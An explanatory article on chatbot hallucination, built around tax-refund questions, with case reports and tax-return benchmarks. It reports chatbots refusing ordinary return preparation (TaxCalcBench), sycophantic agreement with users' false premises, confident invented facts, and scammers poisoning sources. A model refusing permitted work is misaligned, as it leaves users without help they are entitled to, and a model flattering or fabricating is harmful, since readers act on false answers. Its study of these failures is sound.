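# Confident factual errors by chatbots: wrong answers on tax refunds and safety, and why models give them

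## How a chatbot comes to answer a question about a tax refund

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes state false things as settled fact, which researchers usually call hallucination. The errors range from a wrong birthday to a government payment that does not exist, and they do most harm when a reader acts on the answer without checking it. Each of these chatbots runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from text to assign probabilities to what comes next. The way the program produces an answer explains much about when the answer is likely to be wrong. Tax refunds are a convenient example because official sources exist for most questions about them.

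A hypothetical taxpayer in the United States has filed a return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, and is waiting for a refund. She asks a chatbot how long refunds usually take, whether the government is sending out a new payment this month, how much her refund should be, and whether it has reached her bank. These similar-sounding questions require quite different information.

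The usual wait for a tax refund changes little from year to year. The IRS's *Refunds* page gives three weeks from the filing date for an electronic return and six weeks or more for a mailed one. The IRS gave much the same figure for electronic returns four years earlier, in *Reasons why some tax refunds filed electronically take longer than 21 days* (2022). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *2026 Filing Season* (2026) that nine in ten direct-deposit refunds went out within 21 days. But the law requires the IRS to wait until mid-February to send refunds that include certain credits for lower-income families, and refunds by paper check became much slower in 2026 as the agency moved towards paying by direct deposit only.

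Whether a new federal payment is due this month depends on what Congress has enacted and what the Treasury has scheduled, so the answer can change from one month to the next. The usual waiting time for a refund does not affect the answer. A question about a new payment can also contain a false premise, or untrue assumption. For example, "When will my new payment arrive?" assumes that there is one.

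In outline, a taxpayer's refund is the tax withheld from her wages, plus any credits that the government pays out in cash, minus the tax she owes for the year. If her employer withheld $6,200, she owes $4,900 and she has no such credits, her refund is $1,300. If she can also deduct $2,000 of overtime pay and her top tax rate is 12 percent, her tax falls by $240 and the refund rises to $1,540. The arithmetic is easy, but it requires her own figures and the current law. Deductions for tips and overtime were new in the 2026 filing season, and the IRS told the GAO that they helped to raise the average refund by $333, to $3,275. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which issues refunds, may also subtract past-due child support or state tax.

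Only private records show whether a refund has arrived. The IRS's *About Where's My Refund?* page describes the three stages shown in its tracking tool: return received, refund approved and refund sent. To see them, the taxpayer must enter her Social Security or taxpayer number, her filing status and the exact dollar amount she expects. She gets a personal refund date only once the IRS has approved the refund. AARP, the American organisation for older people, allows up to five days after the refund is sent for the money to show in the account, and the IRS (2025) lists bank processing among the causes of delay. Only the bank and its customer can see this last step. A chatbot without access to these records cannot know whether the refund has arrived, however much it has learned about taxes.

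### From training text to an answer

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text, much of it from the internet. It assigns probabilities to the next word (strictly a token, which may be only part of a word), and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that actually follows becomes slightly more probable. Over a huge number of repetitions, the model learns grammar, style and many facts. Anything it has learned about refunds is stored in the same numbers as its command of English, not in a table of facts that someone could read.

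Post-training turns this raw predictor into an assistant. Developers show it example conversations, score its answers with human or automated ratings, and set it graded tasks such as mathematics problems. Part of this process, called preference training, rewards answers that human raters prefer or that a model of their ratings scores highly. Raters may like agreement as well as accuracy, so this can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A taxpayer who writes that she has heard about the new payment and only wants the date invites the model to agree that the payment exists, whether or not it does.

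When she sends her question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the answer is complete. Some newer models write out their working before they answer, and they produce it in the same way. If the answer so far reads "Your refund should arrive by March", a number would continue the sentence well, and the model gives some probability to each number from 1 to 31. The software can then pick one of these numbers even if no record of her refund exists.

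Many chatbots use retrieval, in which software fetches web pages or documents and gives them to the model before it answers. A model given the IRS's refund page is more likely to answer "three weeks", and a recent announcement can supply information missing from the training text. But the model still writes its answer token by token, so it can misstate the page. The web search may also return a poor page, and it cannot find the user's bank statement.

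A model can write a fluent sentence about a refund date whether or not it has learned the date. The form of such a sentence recurs across many documents, so the model learns it well, but one person's date may appear once or never. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast between spelling, which follows patterns that a model can learn, and birthdays, which don't. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model with some 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. His birthday is in the autumn, but in three attempts the model gave three different wrong dates: "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January.

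They also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles and three different years, and none had the right title or year. DeepSeek placed the degree at Harvard and Llama placed it at MIT. These are single examples from May 2025, chosen to illustrate a point, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. They do show that a chatbot's answer can read as complete even when the chatbot lacks the fact.

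Kalai and colleagues attribute confident errors to fitting a model to the statistics of language, and then to tests that reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. They reject the explanation that the word-by-word procedure itself is to blame, since people also produce one word at a time. Their account uses the singleton rate, which is the share of facts of one kind that appear exactly once in the training text.

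### Kinds of wrong answer

A hallucination here means a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a chatbot hallucinates if it writes "The IRS deposited your refund on Tuesday" when no deposit took place and the model just produced a likely-looking sentence. Other wrong answers can look the same but have different causes.

A chatbot can give an answer that was once correct but is now out of date. Refunds by paper check took 13 days on average in the 2025 season and 36 days in 2026, according to the GAO, so a chatbot relying on 2025 text could mislead a taxpayer who has not given the IRS bank details. The IRS's *Tax filing season progressing smoothly with timely refund processing* explains that she should now expect a check six weeks after the agency sends a notice asking for those details. A chatbot that retrieves official pages can make the same kind of mistake,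 because old pages stay online. The IRS has marked its March 2022 release as historical, but the text still tells people whose 2020 returns are still unprocessed to enter zero as their prior-year income when they file electronically. A chatbot could repeat this instruction to someone it doesn't apply to. Pages without a historical label can also disagree. The IRS's *Where's My Refund? fact sheet* says the status of an electronic return appears within 36 hours, while the agency's main refund page says 24.

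In a calculation error, the chatbot starts with the right figures but does the arithmetic wrong. If it subtracts $4,900 from $6,200 and gets $1,400 instead of $1,300, a calculator would fix the error, but more training on tax law would not. The line between calculation errors and hallucinations is a matter of convention. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word has one. They count this as an intrinsic hallucination, meaning one that contradicts the user's prompt. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training text or the outside world.

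A model can also give a false answer by repeating a rumour it did not make up. If enough websites announce a payment that Congress never approved, a model can learn the claim in pretraining or retrieve it when answering, and then repeat it. Someone may have planted the false pages or documents on purpose so that models would learn or retrieve them, a practice called source poisoning.

Some researchers define hallucination differently. *Innovation* (2026) uses a mathematical framework from Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is whatever belongs to the source of the training documents and a hallucination is anything outside it, whether or not it is true. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. Under this definition, repeating a rumour found in the source is not a hallucination, but producing a true statement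 that the source lacks is. The choice of definition matters a great deal for text from the open web, but little for the later theory of Kalai and colleagues, which assumes that the training text has no errors and so cannot be the origin of a falsehood.

Readers often cannot tell from a wrong answer why the chatbot gave it. In 2021 the IRS sent out a third Economic Impact Payment, a form of pandemic relief. A chatbot that announces such a payment today might be drawing on an old news report, a recent rumour or no particular document. Or the user may have asked for the false statement, which a screenshot of the reply alone would not show.

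### Confidence and calibration

Calibration is how closely a chatbot's stated or computed confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a chatbot gives 100 answers with 90 percent confidence and 90 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Good calibration guarantees less than it may seem to. In the well-calibrated case, ten answers are still wrong, and the taxpayer cannot tell which ten. A program that picks birthdays at random and gives each a confidence of 1 in 365 is also well calibrated, though it has no information about the birthdays and is almost always wrong. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues note that a language model that treats every possible string of text as equally likely passes their test of calibration, though it contains no information about the language. "Confidence" may also mean either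 a probability inside the model or a word such as "definitely" in the answer. The taxpayer normally sees only the wording, which may not match the probability.

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. Any chatbot that cannot see the records should abstain when she asks about the bank deposit.

### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

In people, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there. Critics object that applying the word to a language model implies that it perceives things and sincerely tries to report them. Kalai and colleagues keep the term but acknowledge that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience".

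Some writers prefer the term "confabulation", which in neurology means producing false memories without intending to deceive, as patients with certain kinds of brain damage or dementia do. The term suits the invented refund date fairly well, because the model has filled a gap with something plausible. But it makes the false answer sound like a special event, when the model produces a correct date by the same procedure.

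Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reject both words. They prefer "bullshit", a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished it from lying by the speaker's intent. A liar wants the listener to believe a statement he thinks is false, while a bullshitter does not care whether his statement is true and hides that indifference. They also divide bullshit into two kinds. Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, describes the soft kind as any utterance produced without regard for the truth, and the hard kind as involving an attempt to deceive the audience about the nature of the enterprise.

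They argue that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, which in their view aims at text that reads like a person's. Either way, it is indifferent to truth. Calling its output hard bullshit requires the further claim that a system built to imitate a human speaker in some sense intends to pass for one, and they accept that this depends on contested views of the mind.

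Their term has the clear advantage of also covering statements that are true by luck. Suppose the chatbot tells the taxpayer that her refund arrived on Tuesday, and it happens to be right. The statement is true, so it is not a hallucination. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would still call it bullshit, because the deposit had no effect on what the chatbot said, and the taxpayer had no better reason to rely on this statement than on a false one.

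The premise about design is more doubtful. It fits pretraining well, but developers also use post-training to make answers more accurate, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which such methods reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' output. A system trained to give true answers is not simply indifferent to truth, even if it has no attitudes of its own. Whether that training amounts to "regard for the truth" depends on what the phrase means, which can't be determined by counting errors.

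Calling a wrong refund date by any of the three words does not make it a lie. To lie, the model would have to believe the date was false and give it in order to make the taxpayer believe it. A model can produce the same wrong date by predicting text, without meeting either condition, so the false answer alone is not evidence of an intent to deceive.

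## Case reports: false answers on tax and safety

For much of 2025, online posts and articles falsely announced federal payments of $1,390, $1,702 or $2,000, often as a "direct deposit" from the IRS. Chatbots had a great deal of this false text to learn from or retrieve, so a user who asked about her deposit might well have received a false answer. But there appears to be no published case of a chatbot telling a user that one of these deposits had arrived or was due, and the documented tax errors concern other questions.

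### The rumoured deposits of 2025

By late July 2025, claims of new federal checks worth between $1,390 and $5,000 were circulating on social media, according to the fact check *Stimulus check rumors spread online* (2025). The $1,390 version spread widely on 15 August. Posts claimed that the IRS and the Treasury had approved checks for low- and middle-income people, to go out by the end of the summer. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No, taxpayers will not receive new stimulus checks this summer* (2025), an IRS official said that no new checks of any amount were coming that summer. Such payments need an act of Congress, and none had passed.

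The IRS also pinned a warning to one of its X accounts, quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS debunks stimulus check rumors*: "Watch out for stimulus check scams. The Recovery Rebate Credit has expired." That credit may be one source of the rumour. It let people who had missed a pandemic payment claim up to $1,400 on their 2021 tax return, and early in 2025 the IRS announced that it would distribute about $2.4 billion to people who had not claimed it. The last day to file for it was 15 April. In July, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill to pay at least $600 a person out of tariff revenue, which neither chamber had passed. Anyone who confused the expired credit with the pending bill could conclude that a new payment of about $1,400 was coming. This is only a plausible reconstruction, since FOX 13 News' *$1,390 IRS stimulus checks are not in the works, despite viral rumors* lists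 the rumour's author and the reason for its timing as unknown.

The $1,702 figure came from Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil and mineral revenue. FOX 5 DC's *$1,702 stimulus payment?* links the viral posts to this dividend, which was $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The July fact check wrongly gave the 2025 dividend as $1,702. A chatbot that retrieved it could correctly deny that there was a federal payment and still give an Alaskan the wrong dividend amount.

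The $2,000 figure came from a real proposal by President Donald Trump to pay Americans a "dividend" out of tariff revenue. In November 2025 KTVU's *Is a new stimulus payment coming?* described it as a proposal that had not been approved. Two months later an advertising email announced that the dividend was "live". Specht (2026), in *Scam emails falsely claims people ‘must act’*, rated that claim false for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, because Trump had pledged the money but the government had not paid it. Congress had still not approved the payment in March 2026, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Stimulus payment March 2026, IRS direct deposit relief, tariff dividend*. A correct answer about this payment has to distinguish between money that has been promised, approved by law, and paid.

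The rumours continued after each denial. IBTimes UK's *IRS Warns Americans After Fake 'October Stimulus Checks' Go Viral* describes a new wave promising deposits of between $1,400 and $2,000, which began in late September and spread across TikTok, Facebook and X. That autumn the news site Blavity listed $1,390, $1,702 and $2,000 as false amounts. FOX 5 New York's *IRS direct deposit relief payment in November* then denied a November version.

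Some of the people who spread such claims earn money from them. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, attributes part of the problem to "content farms", websites that publish large amounts of poor and often machine-written text to sell advertising. She told AARP that imminent stimulus checks were a staple of these sites (*No, Social Security Beneficiaries Are Not Getting a Fourth Stimulus Check*). NewsGuard had by then identified more than 1,100 supposed news sites that ran with little or no human oversight. An earlier rumour, of an $8,700 check, also seems to have drawn on content farms, according to WTSP's *No, the IRS is not sending out $8,700 stimulus checks*.

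The IRS (2020) warned of text messages that announced a $1,200 direct deposit and linked to a page for stealing bank details. In *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert*, Abel, Parthasarathy and colleagues describe a later and larger scheme. Its operators set up 113 web domains, used AI to write sensational articles for them, and got the articles into the personalised news feed that Google shows on Android phones and in its Chrome browser. One headline read "$1390 IRS Deposit Approved". Readers who clicked were asked to allow notifications, and those who agreed received fake alerts about arrest warrants, bank deposits and missed calls from "Mom". Abel and colleagues work for HUMAN, which sells protection against advertising fraud, but Google confirmed to them that it had changed the feed to keep such material out.

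In that scheme, an AI system probably wrote that the IRS had approved a $1,390 deposit. It did so because the operators wanted the false statement, so the headline is not evidence of how a chatbot would answer a taxpayer who sincerely asked.

The closest case of a chatbot repeating a rumour in answer to a sincere question concerns driving licences. ConsumerAffairs' *Is AI making it easier to spread false information as news?* reports that its staff asked ChatGPT for a list of news stories affecting older adults. The list included a story that the federal government was introducing tougher driving-licence rules for older people. The story was false, since the states make those rules, and the fact-checking site Snopes had already debunked it. As ConsumerAffairs describes it, the question did not invite the error. The article also found that a Google search for "1390 stimulus checks" returned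 many articles reporting the payment as fact. A chatbot could presumably repeat a widely copied rumour about a deposit in the same way.

ChatGPT gave a better answer to a writer for the personal finance site GOBankingRates, who asked how to spend the $2,000 tariff dividend. The question implied that the payment was coming, but *I Asked ChatGPT How To Spend the Trump $2K Dividend in 2026* reports that the reply began by warning readers not to count on the money. This was a single reply, and another user might have received a different one.

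The lack of a published case of a chatbot giving a false deposit date is weak evidence that chatbots handled the question well. The fact-checkers were examining social media posts, so they would have missed any false date that a user received in a private chat and didn't share.

### Credits, cryptocurrency and penalties

In December 2025, Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary that appears above some search results, gave wrong answers about a federal tax credit that had expired at the end of September. The credit had been worth $7,500 to buyers of qualifying electric cars. Andy Kalmowitz of the motoring site Jalopnik searched for 20 electric cars to see whether the summaries would list them as eligible. According to CleanTechnica's *Google AI Giving Wrong Information On US EV Tax Credit*, the AI Overview treated 19 as eligible and was right only about the Jeep Wagoneer S. CleanTechnica's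 editor, Zachary Shahan, then searched for the Hyundai Ioniq 5 and read that it was "back on the list!"

The summaries correctly gave the old conditions, including assembly in the United States, a price under $80,000 and a limit on the buyer's income, and missed only that the credit had ended. This looks more like outdated information than invention, and the line about the Ioniq 5 would have made sense in an article written while the credit existed. Kalmowitz searched for 20 cars but tested a single fact, so his result is closer to one error found 19 times than to 19 separate errors. It isn't an error rate for tax questions in general. Neither writer identified a buyer who had lost money, though a shopper who relied on the answer stood to lose the full $7,500.

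Old pages on the IRS website can cause the same kind of error. Caroline Bruckner, a tax professor at American University, warned in CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* that a chatbot may summarise deductions that no longer apply when asked a general question about them. The mistake would be harder to spot if the chatbot cited an official IRS page.

Joshua Youngblood, who helps people in disputes with the IRS, told Bloomberg in March 2026 about a client who got into trouble with the agency because of a chatbot's false answer about cryptocurrency income. According to Shibu (2026), in *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes*, the chatbot assured the client that income under $3,000 did not need reporting, but the IRS disagreed. PYMNTS's *As Tax Deadline Approaches, Consumers Are Going to AI Before Filing* tells the same story but also relies on Bloomberg, so it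 is not independent confirmation. Neither account gives the tax or penalty at stake.

Youngblood's explanation was that "ChatGPT is really good at telling you what you want to hear", which is a fair description of sycophancy. Testing that explanation would require the client's exact words, because "Do I have to report $2,500 of crypto income?" is neutral, while "Small amounts of crypto don't count, do they?" invites agreement. The model might also have carried over a threshold from another tax rule or repeated bad advice from a web forum, and either would produce the same sentence about $3,000 as sycophancy would.

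Shibu relays another case from Bloomberg, in which Zhiyao Pei, a consultant, asked three chatbots how California's franchise tax would affect his business. They gave different answers, and Google's Gemini called another chatbot's work a "hallucination". Pei paid the largest amount suggested. Nobody knows whether he suffered any harm. He lost money if that amount was too high, but an overpayment is less likely than an underpayment to bring a letter from the tax office.

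*Romanian Taxpayers Penalized After Relying on AI Chatbot for Tax Advice* is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international body of mostly wealthy countries. According to the entry, two Romanians misunderstood their tax obligations after chatbots gave them incorrect advice, and the tax authorities charged them significant penalties and interest. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the entry does not include the chatbots' names, the questions, the answers, the correct rules or the sums. It is a reason to look for the original Romanian report, but on its own it is poor evidence that the advice caused the penalties, because the taxpayers might have misread a correct answer or left out a fact that changed it.

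The IRS now urges taxpayers not to rely on AI-generated answers to complex tax questions, according to *IRS releases 2026 Dirty Dozen list of tax scams*, a summary of the agency's annual list by the law firm Farrell Fritz. In the list itself, *Dirty Dozen tax scams for 2026*, the IRS also warns about viral "tax hacks" on social media, which can lead people to claim credits they don't qualify for.

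### A mountain and a police line

People have less time to correct a safety error than a tax error. In 2026, three hikers used Gemini to plan a climb of Mount Shasta in northern California, according to Financial Express, citing the Chicago Tribune. The county sheriff said Gemini had advised them to take much less food and water than they needed. They had allowed eight hours to reach the summit and got there at 7 p.m. They tried to come down in the dark and spent the night in a canyon before rescuers reached them. The sheriff's office later told visitors not to rely solely on AI to plan their trips.

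The hikers had too little food and water for the trip they ended up taking, but it is less clear that Gemini gave a false answer to the question they asked. Fit people need different supplies for an eight-hour climb than for two days on the mountain, and the published account does not say what the hikers told Gemini about their pace, experience or start time. A good answer might have asked for these details or told them when to turn back, so the advice could have been dangerous without containing a false statement. More water would not have brought them to the summit before dark, and Financial Express notes that it is unclear how much of the blame belongs to the hikers.

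In AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results*, Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, says that the top Google result for the non-emergency police line in Salem, Oregon, gave her husband's private number. Strangers trying to reach the police left him voicemails instead, reporting, for example, an erratic driver on the highway.

Mitchell says that her husband's number appeared nowhere else on the internet, and she concludes that Google's AI made it up. Her explanation is plausible, since telephone numbers follow no pattern that a model could learn, and an invented number with a local area code has a fair chance of belonging to somebody. The evidence is indirect, because an outsider cannot search all the text that Google's systems have processed. But several members of the public reached the same wrong man, so the error did not depend on one user's odd prompt.

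Wrong phone numbers can also come from fraud, through source poisoning. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025) reports that scammers had exploited Google's and OpenAI's systems to display fake customer-service numbers, and that users who trusted the numbers lost money. The caller in Salem and the caller to a fake helpline both see a number presented with confidence, but the two errors need different remedies. Google could reduce errors like the one in Salem by showing a number only when it appears on a page belonging to the organisation. To reduce fraud, it also has to check that the page really does belong to the organisation.

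Google told AARP that its AI Overviews were about as accurate as its other established search features, and that billions of daily queries were bound to produce some oddities. Even if both statements are true, they are little comfort, because a rare error in a police number matters more than a common error in a film's running time.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company may have to pay when someone loses money by acting on a false answer from its chatbot. In the best-known ruling on this point, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It answered that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount afterwards, within 90 days. The airline's policy required passengers to apply before they travelled, and Air Canada refused his claim. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small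 claims in that Canadian province, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that he called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The airline also pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have trusted that page over the chatbot, since the airline had provided both.

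The decision required little law specific to AI. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by lawyers, it rested on ordinary legal elements: the airline owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care, its chatbot gave him inaccurate information, he relied on that information, and his reliance caused his loss. It is unclear whether the chatbot used a large language model or prewritten replies, but the same reasoning applies to either.

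In July 2026 PYMNTS summarised the trend as courts telling companies that they own what their chatbots say. Moffatt alone does not support a claim that broad. Mondaq points out that a Canadian small-claims tribunal does not bind US courts. Mondaq also does not treat every wrong answer as a binding promise. It says that if a chatbot lacks the authority to waive a fee, telling a customer that the fee is waived may not change the contract. The customer may still have a claim for having been misled, or under consumer-protection law.

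Much then depends on whether the customer was reasonable to rely on the answer, which depends partly on the design of the service. Mondaq contrasts a chatbot that gives office hours on a public web page with one inside a customer's account that greets her by name and states her payment deadline. She has far more reason to trust the second. A warning that answers may contain errors is relevant, but it matters less if the company also invites important questions, answers them without qualification and makes it hard to reach a person.

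Mondaq's example of a billing dispute shows how a false answer can lead someone to lose a legal right. Under US credit-card billing rules, a customer who wants to challenge an error generally has to send written notice to a particular address within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. If a bank's chatbot falsely tells her it has opened a dispute, she may let the 60 days pass. The message she typed might not count as formal notice, but the bank would then have to explain why its chatbot told her it had opened a dispute.

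The crypto client and the Romanian taxpayers are in a weaker position than Moffatt was. Air Canada controlled both the chatbot and the fare policy that the chatbot misstated. A tax authority has no part in a general-purpose chatbot's answers about tax rules, and it can still demand the tax. In the Romanian case it also charged penalties and interest. The Moffatt decision does not settle whether a taxpayer can recover any of that from the chatbot's maker. People whom a chatbot has falsely described, as the activist Robby Starbuck alleged in his lawsuit, have a different complaint, because their loss comes from what others believe about them.

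### What case reports leave out

A case report can establish that a kind of error happens, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar questions received good answers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2025 that AI Overviews had passed two billion monthly users, a figure repeated in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). If each of those users read just one summary a month, and one summary in a million contained a dangerous error, there would be 2,000 such errors a month, far more than journalists report. At one in a thousand, there would be two million. A handful of news stories is consistent with either rate. The Deep View adds that even the number of summaries is hard to determine, since many searches do not produce one.

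An organisation that runs its own chatbot may not know how often it gives wrong answers. *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) reports that incorrect answers from the automated chat on the IRS website could lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax found the agency's data on the chatbots' performance unreliable. The IRS therefore has limited means of telling whether they work. In 2024 the chatbots gave predefined answers, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an office within the IRS that helps taxpayers, so these errors may not be hallucinations. A system of that kind goes wrong when it picks the wrong answer or when the answer is out of date.

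Surveys can show what share of people report harm, but they have other problems. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 19 percent said they had lost more than $100 by following financial advice from a chatbot. But Pearl.com, which ran the survey, is a platform for professional services and benefits if people distrust chatbots. The respondents also judged for themselves what had caused their losses. Someone who bought a share on a chatbot's suggestion and saw the price fall could truthfully answer yes, even if the chatbot had stated nothing false.

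Most of the reports also lack a transcript. The crypto client's case rests on an adviser's one-line paraphrase, and the Mount Shasta hikers' case on a sheriff's summary. Without the full conversation, an outsider cannot tell whether the user supplied a false premise, omitted an important fact or ignored a warning further down the answer. The electric-car case is stronger because two writers ran similar searches and described what they saw. Moffatt is also stronger, because the airline had good reason to contest the facts before the tribunal reached its findings.

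The reports usually omit the model version too, and companies change models without renaming the product. The Deep View describes a study of AI Overviews that the company Oumi ran in October and again in February. Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between the two rounds. Kalmowitz ran his electric-car searches in that interval, so "Google's AI Overview" does not identify which model produced his 19 wrong answers. Repeating a search months later may test a different model, so a correct answer would not show that the original report was mistaken, and a wrong one might have a new cause.

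Finally, editors and users choose striking answers to publish. When Google's AI Overview suggested glue to keep cheese on a pizza in 2024, a spokesperson said that such examples came from very uncommon queries and did not represent most people's experience, Fortune (2024) reported. Google had an interest in saying so, but the point about selection is sound. An absurd answer about pizza spreads more widely than a deadline that is wrong by a week, although fewer people would act on it. Successes are selected in a similar way. CBS News mentions an X user who credited the Grok chatbot with raising a tax refund by $1,400. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, responded with a post promoting it for tax help. The larger refund is a success only if the return is correct, and the IRS may not examine the return until long after the post has circulated.

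## Tests that put the same questions to many chatbots

Testers put the same set of questions to several chatbots and count the wrong answers. Because they know how many questions they asked, they can calculate an error rate, which case reports can't provide. The rate depends on which questions they choose, which version of each product they use and how often they ask. It also depends on what they count as wrong, so two testers could publish very different rates for the same answers.

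### Working out a whole tax return

In early 2026 The New York Times asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to work out the federal tax of eight fictional people. The newspaper's article, republished as The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026), reports that the chatbots missed the correct refund or balance due by more than $2,000 on average. The cases came from training materials by TaxSlayer, which sells tax filing and so competes with chatbots for this work. The article also discloses that The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

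An average error of $2,000 doesn't show how many returns were wrong. Eight returns would have that average if each were wrong by $2,000, or if one were wrong by $16,000 and the other seven were correct. The article does not give the number of correct returns, the model versions or the number of attempts at each case.

The chatbots did better when the reporters used the most advanced models and gave them every figure sorted by IRS document. In one case Claude identified a missing form, downloaded it and calculated the refund correctly. In another it calculated a smaller refund than the person was owed. All four chatbots did well at answering simple tax questions and explaining IRS forms in everyday language. But a clear and correct explanation of a deduction gives a taxpayer little reason to assume that the same chatbot will apply it correctly to her return.

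*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested only the calculation, giving four models all the information needed for 51 fairly simple federal returns for the 2024 tax year. Each model attempted each return four times at each of five settings, which controlled how much working it could write before it answered. The prompt told the model that it was helping to test tax software, because models sometimes refused to prepare what looked like a real return. A program compared the most important lines of the main tax form with the correct figures.

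The table gives each model's best result at any setting, under three marking rules.

| Model | Returns with every line exact | Returns with every line within $5 | Single lines exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% | 52% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27% | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 41% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 38% | 77% |

Much of the gap between the first two columns arises because models calculate the tax from the brackets instead of looking it up in the IRS's table. In one case, a head of household had a taxable income of $26,000. Claude Opus 4 took 10 percent of the first $16,550 and 12 percent of the remaining $9,450, for a tax of $2,789. But the IRS requires anyone with a taxable income under $100,000 to use a printed table, which gives $2,792 for all incomes from $26,000 up to $26,050, the tax on the middle of that band. The model's answer was therefore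 $3 too low, although its arithmetic was right. Bock and colleagues regard the exact match as the only measure that ultimately matters, since the IRS expects exact returns. Either figure would still be good enough for a taxpayer who just wants to know roughly what she will owe.

Other mistakes were more serious. Claude Sonnet 4 subtracted a $1,212 penalty for early withdrawal of savings from $1,222 of interest and reported taxable interest of $10. The penalty belongs on a different form. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave wrong line numbers for the form that handles a health-insurance credit, then used the wrong federal poverty level to fill it in. Marking that return "incorrect" does not show that it contained both invented details and a wrong calculation.

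Bock and colleagues also found that a single early mistake often carried through to later lines. If mistakes on different lines were independent, and a return had only ten marked lines, a model that got 81 percent of lines right would complete about 12 percent of returns without a mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed nearly a third without a mistake, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in some of the returns.

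Bock and colleagues conclude that conventional tax-calculation software is still needed. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion because they work for Column Tax, which builds such software, but others can check their scores using the published code and data. The more important limitation is that they tested models from the first half of 2025.

In a newer test, the best models scored well above a third. *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, tested nine models, including several current in autumn 2026, on 55 fictional returns for the 2025 tax year. A certified public accountant reviewed every case. Each model received some of the taxpayer's facts, a collection of IRS guidance, a blank return and tools for filling it in. It had to get the remaining facts by asking a simulated taxpayer, which answered only the specific question asked. A model that failed to ask had to leave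 a gap or make something up.

Claude Fable 5.1 got the final outcome of the return right most often, in 81.8 percent of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored best under a stricter rule, which required every field the accountant chose to be correct, with 64.0 percent. Fable 5.1 scored no higher than that under the stricter rule, so it must have reached the right outcome with at least one wrong field on at least 17 percent of the returns.

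The two studies used different returns, and the newer models had IRS guidance and could ask questions, so the rise from 32 to 64 percent does not measure progress. The guidance alone raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect returns by 7.3 percentage points. Still, the claim that leading models get fewer than a third of simple returns right is out of date. Their errors have also become more concentrated. Claude Opus 5.5 made errors on the deduction for medical and dental costs at 5.2 times its average rate. The *TaxLab* paper is still under review and DAPLab has not released the cases, so outsiders cannot check these scores.

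### Answering a single tax question

In 2024 Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post put tax questions to the chatbots that TurboTax and H&R Block had added to their tax software. According to The Trusted Professional's *Tech Columnist*, he found the chatbots unhelpful or wrong as much as half the time.

One of Fowler's questions shows the difference between an unhelpful answer and a wrong one. He asked where a student should file taxes if her family lived in California and she was going to college in Arizona. Thomson Reuters reports that H&R Block's chatbot told him she would need to file in both states, which Fowler counted as wrong. TurboTax's chatbot gave general information about renters' credits and filing extensions. A student who believed H&R Block's chatbot might file a return she didn't need to file, while one who read TurboTax's reply would notice that it hadn't answered her question.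 Intuit, which owns TurboTax, told Thomson Reuters that it had improved its chatbot since the test.

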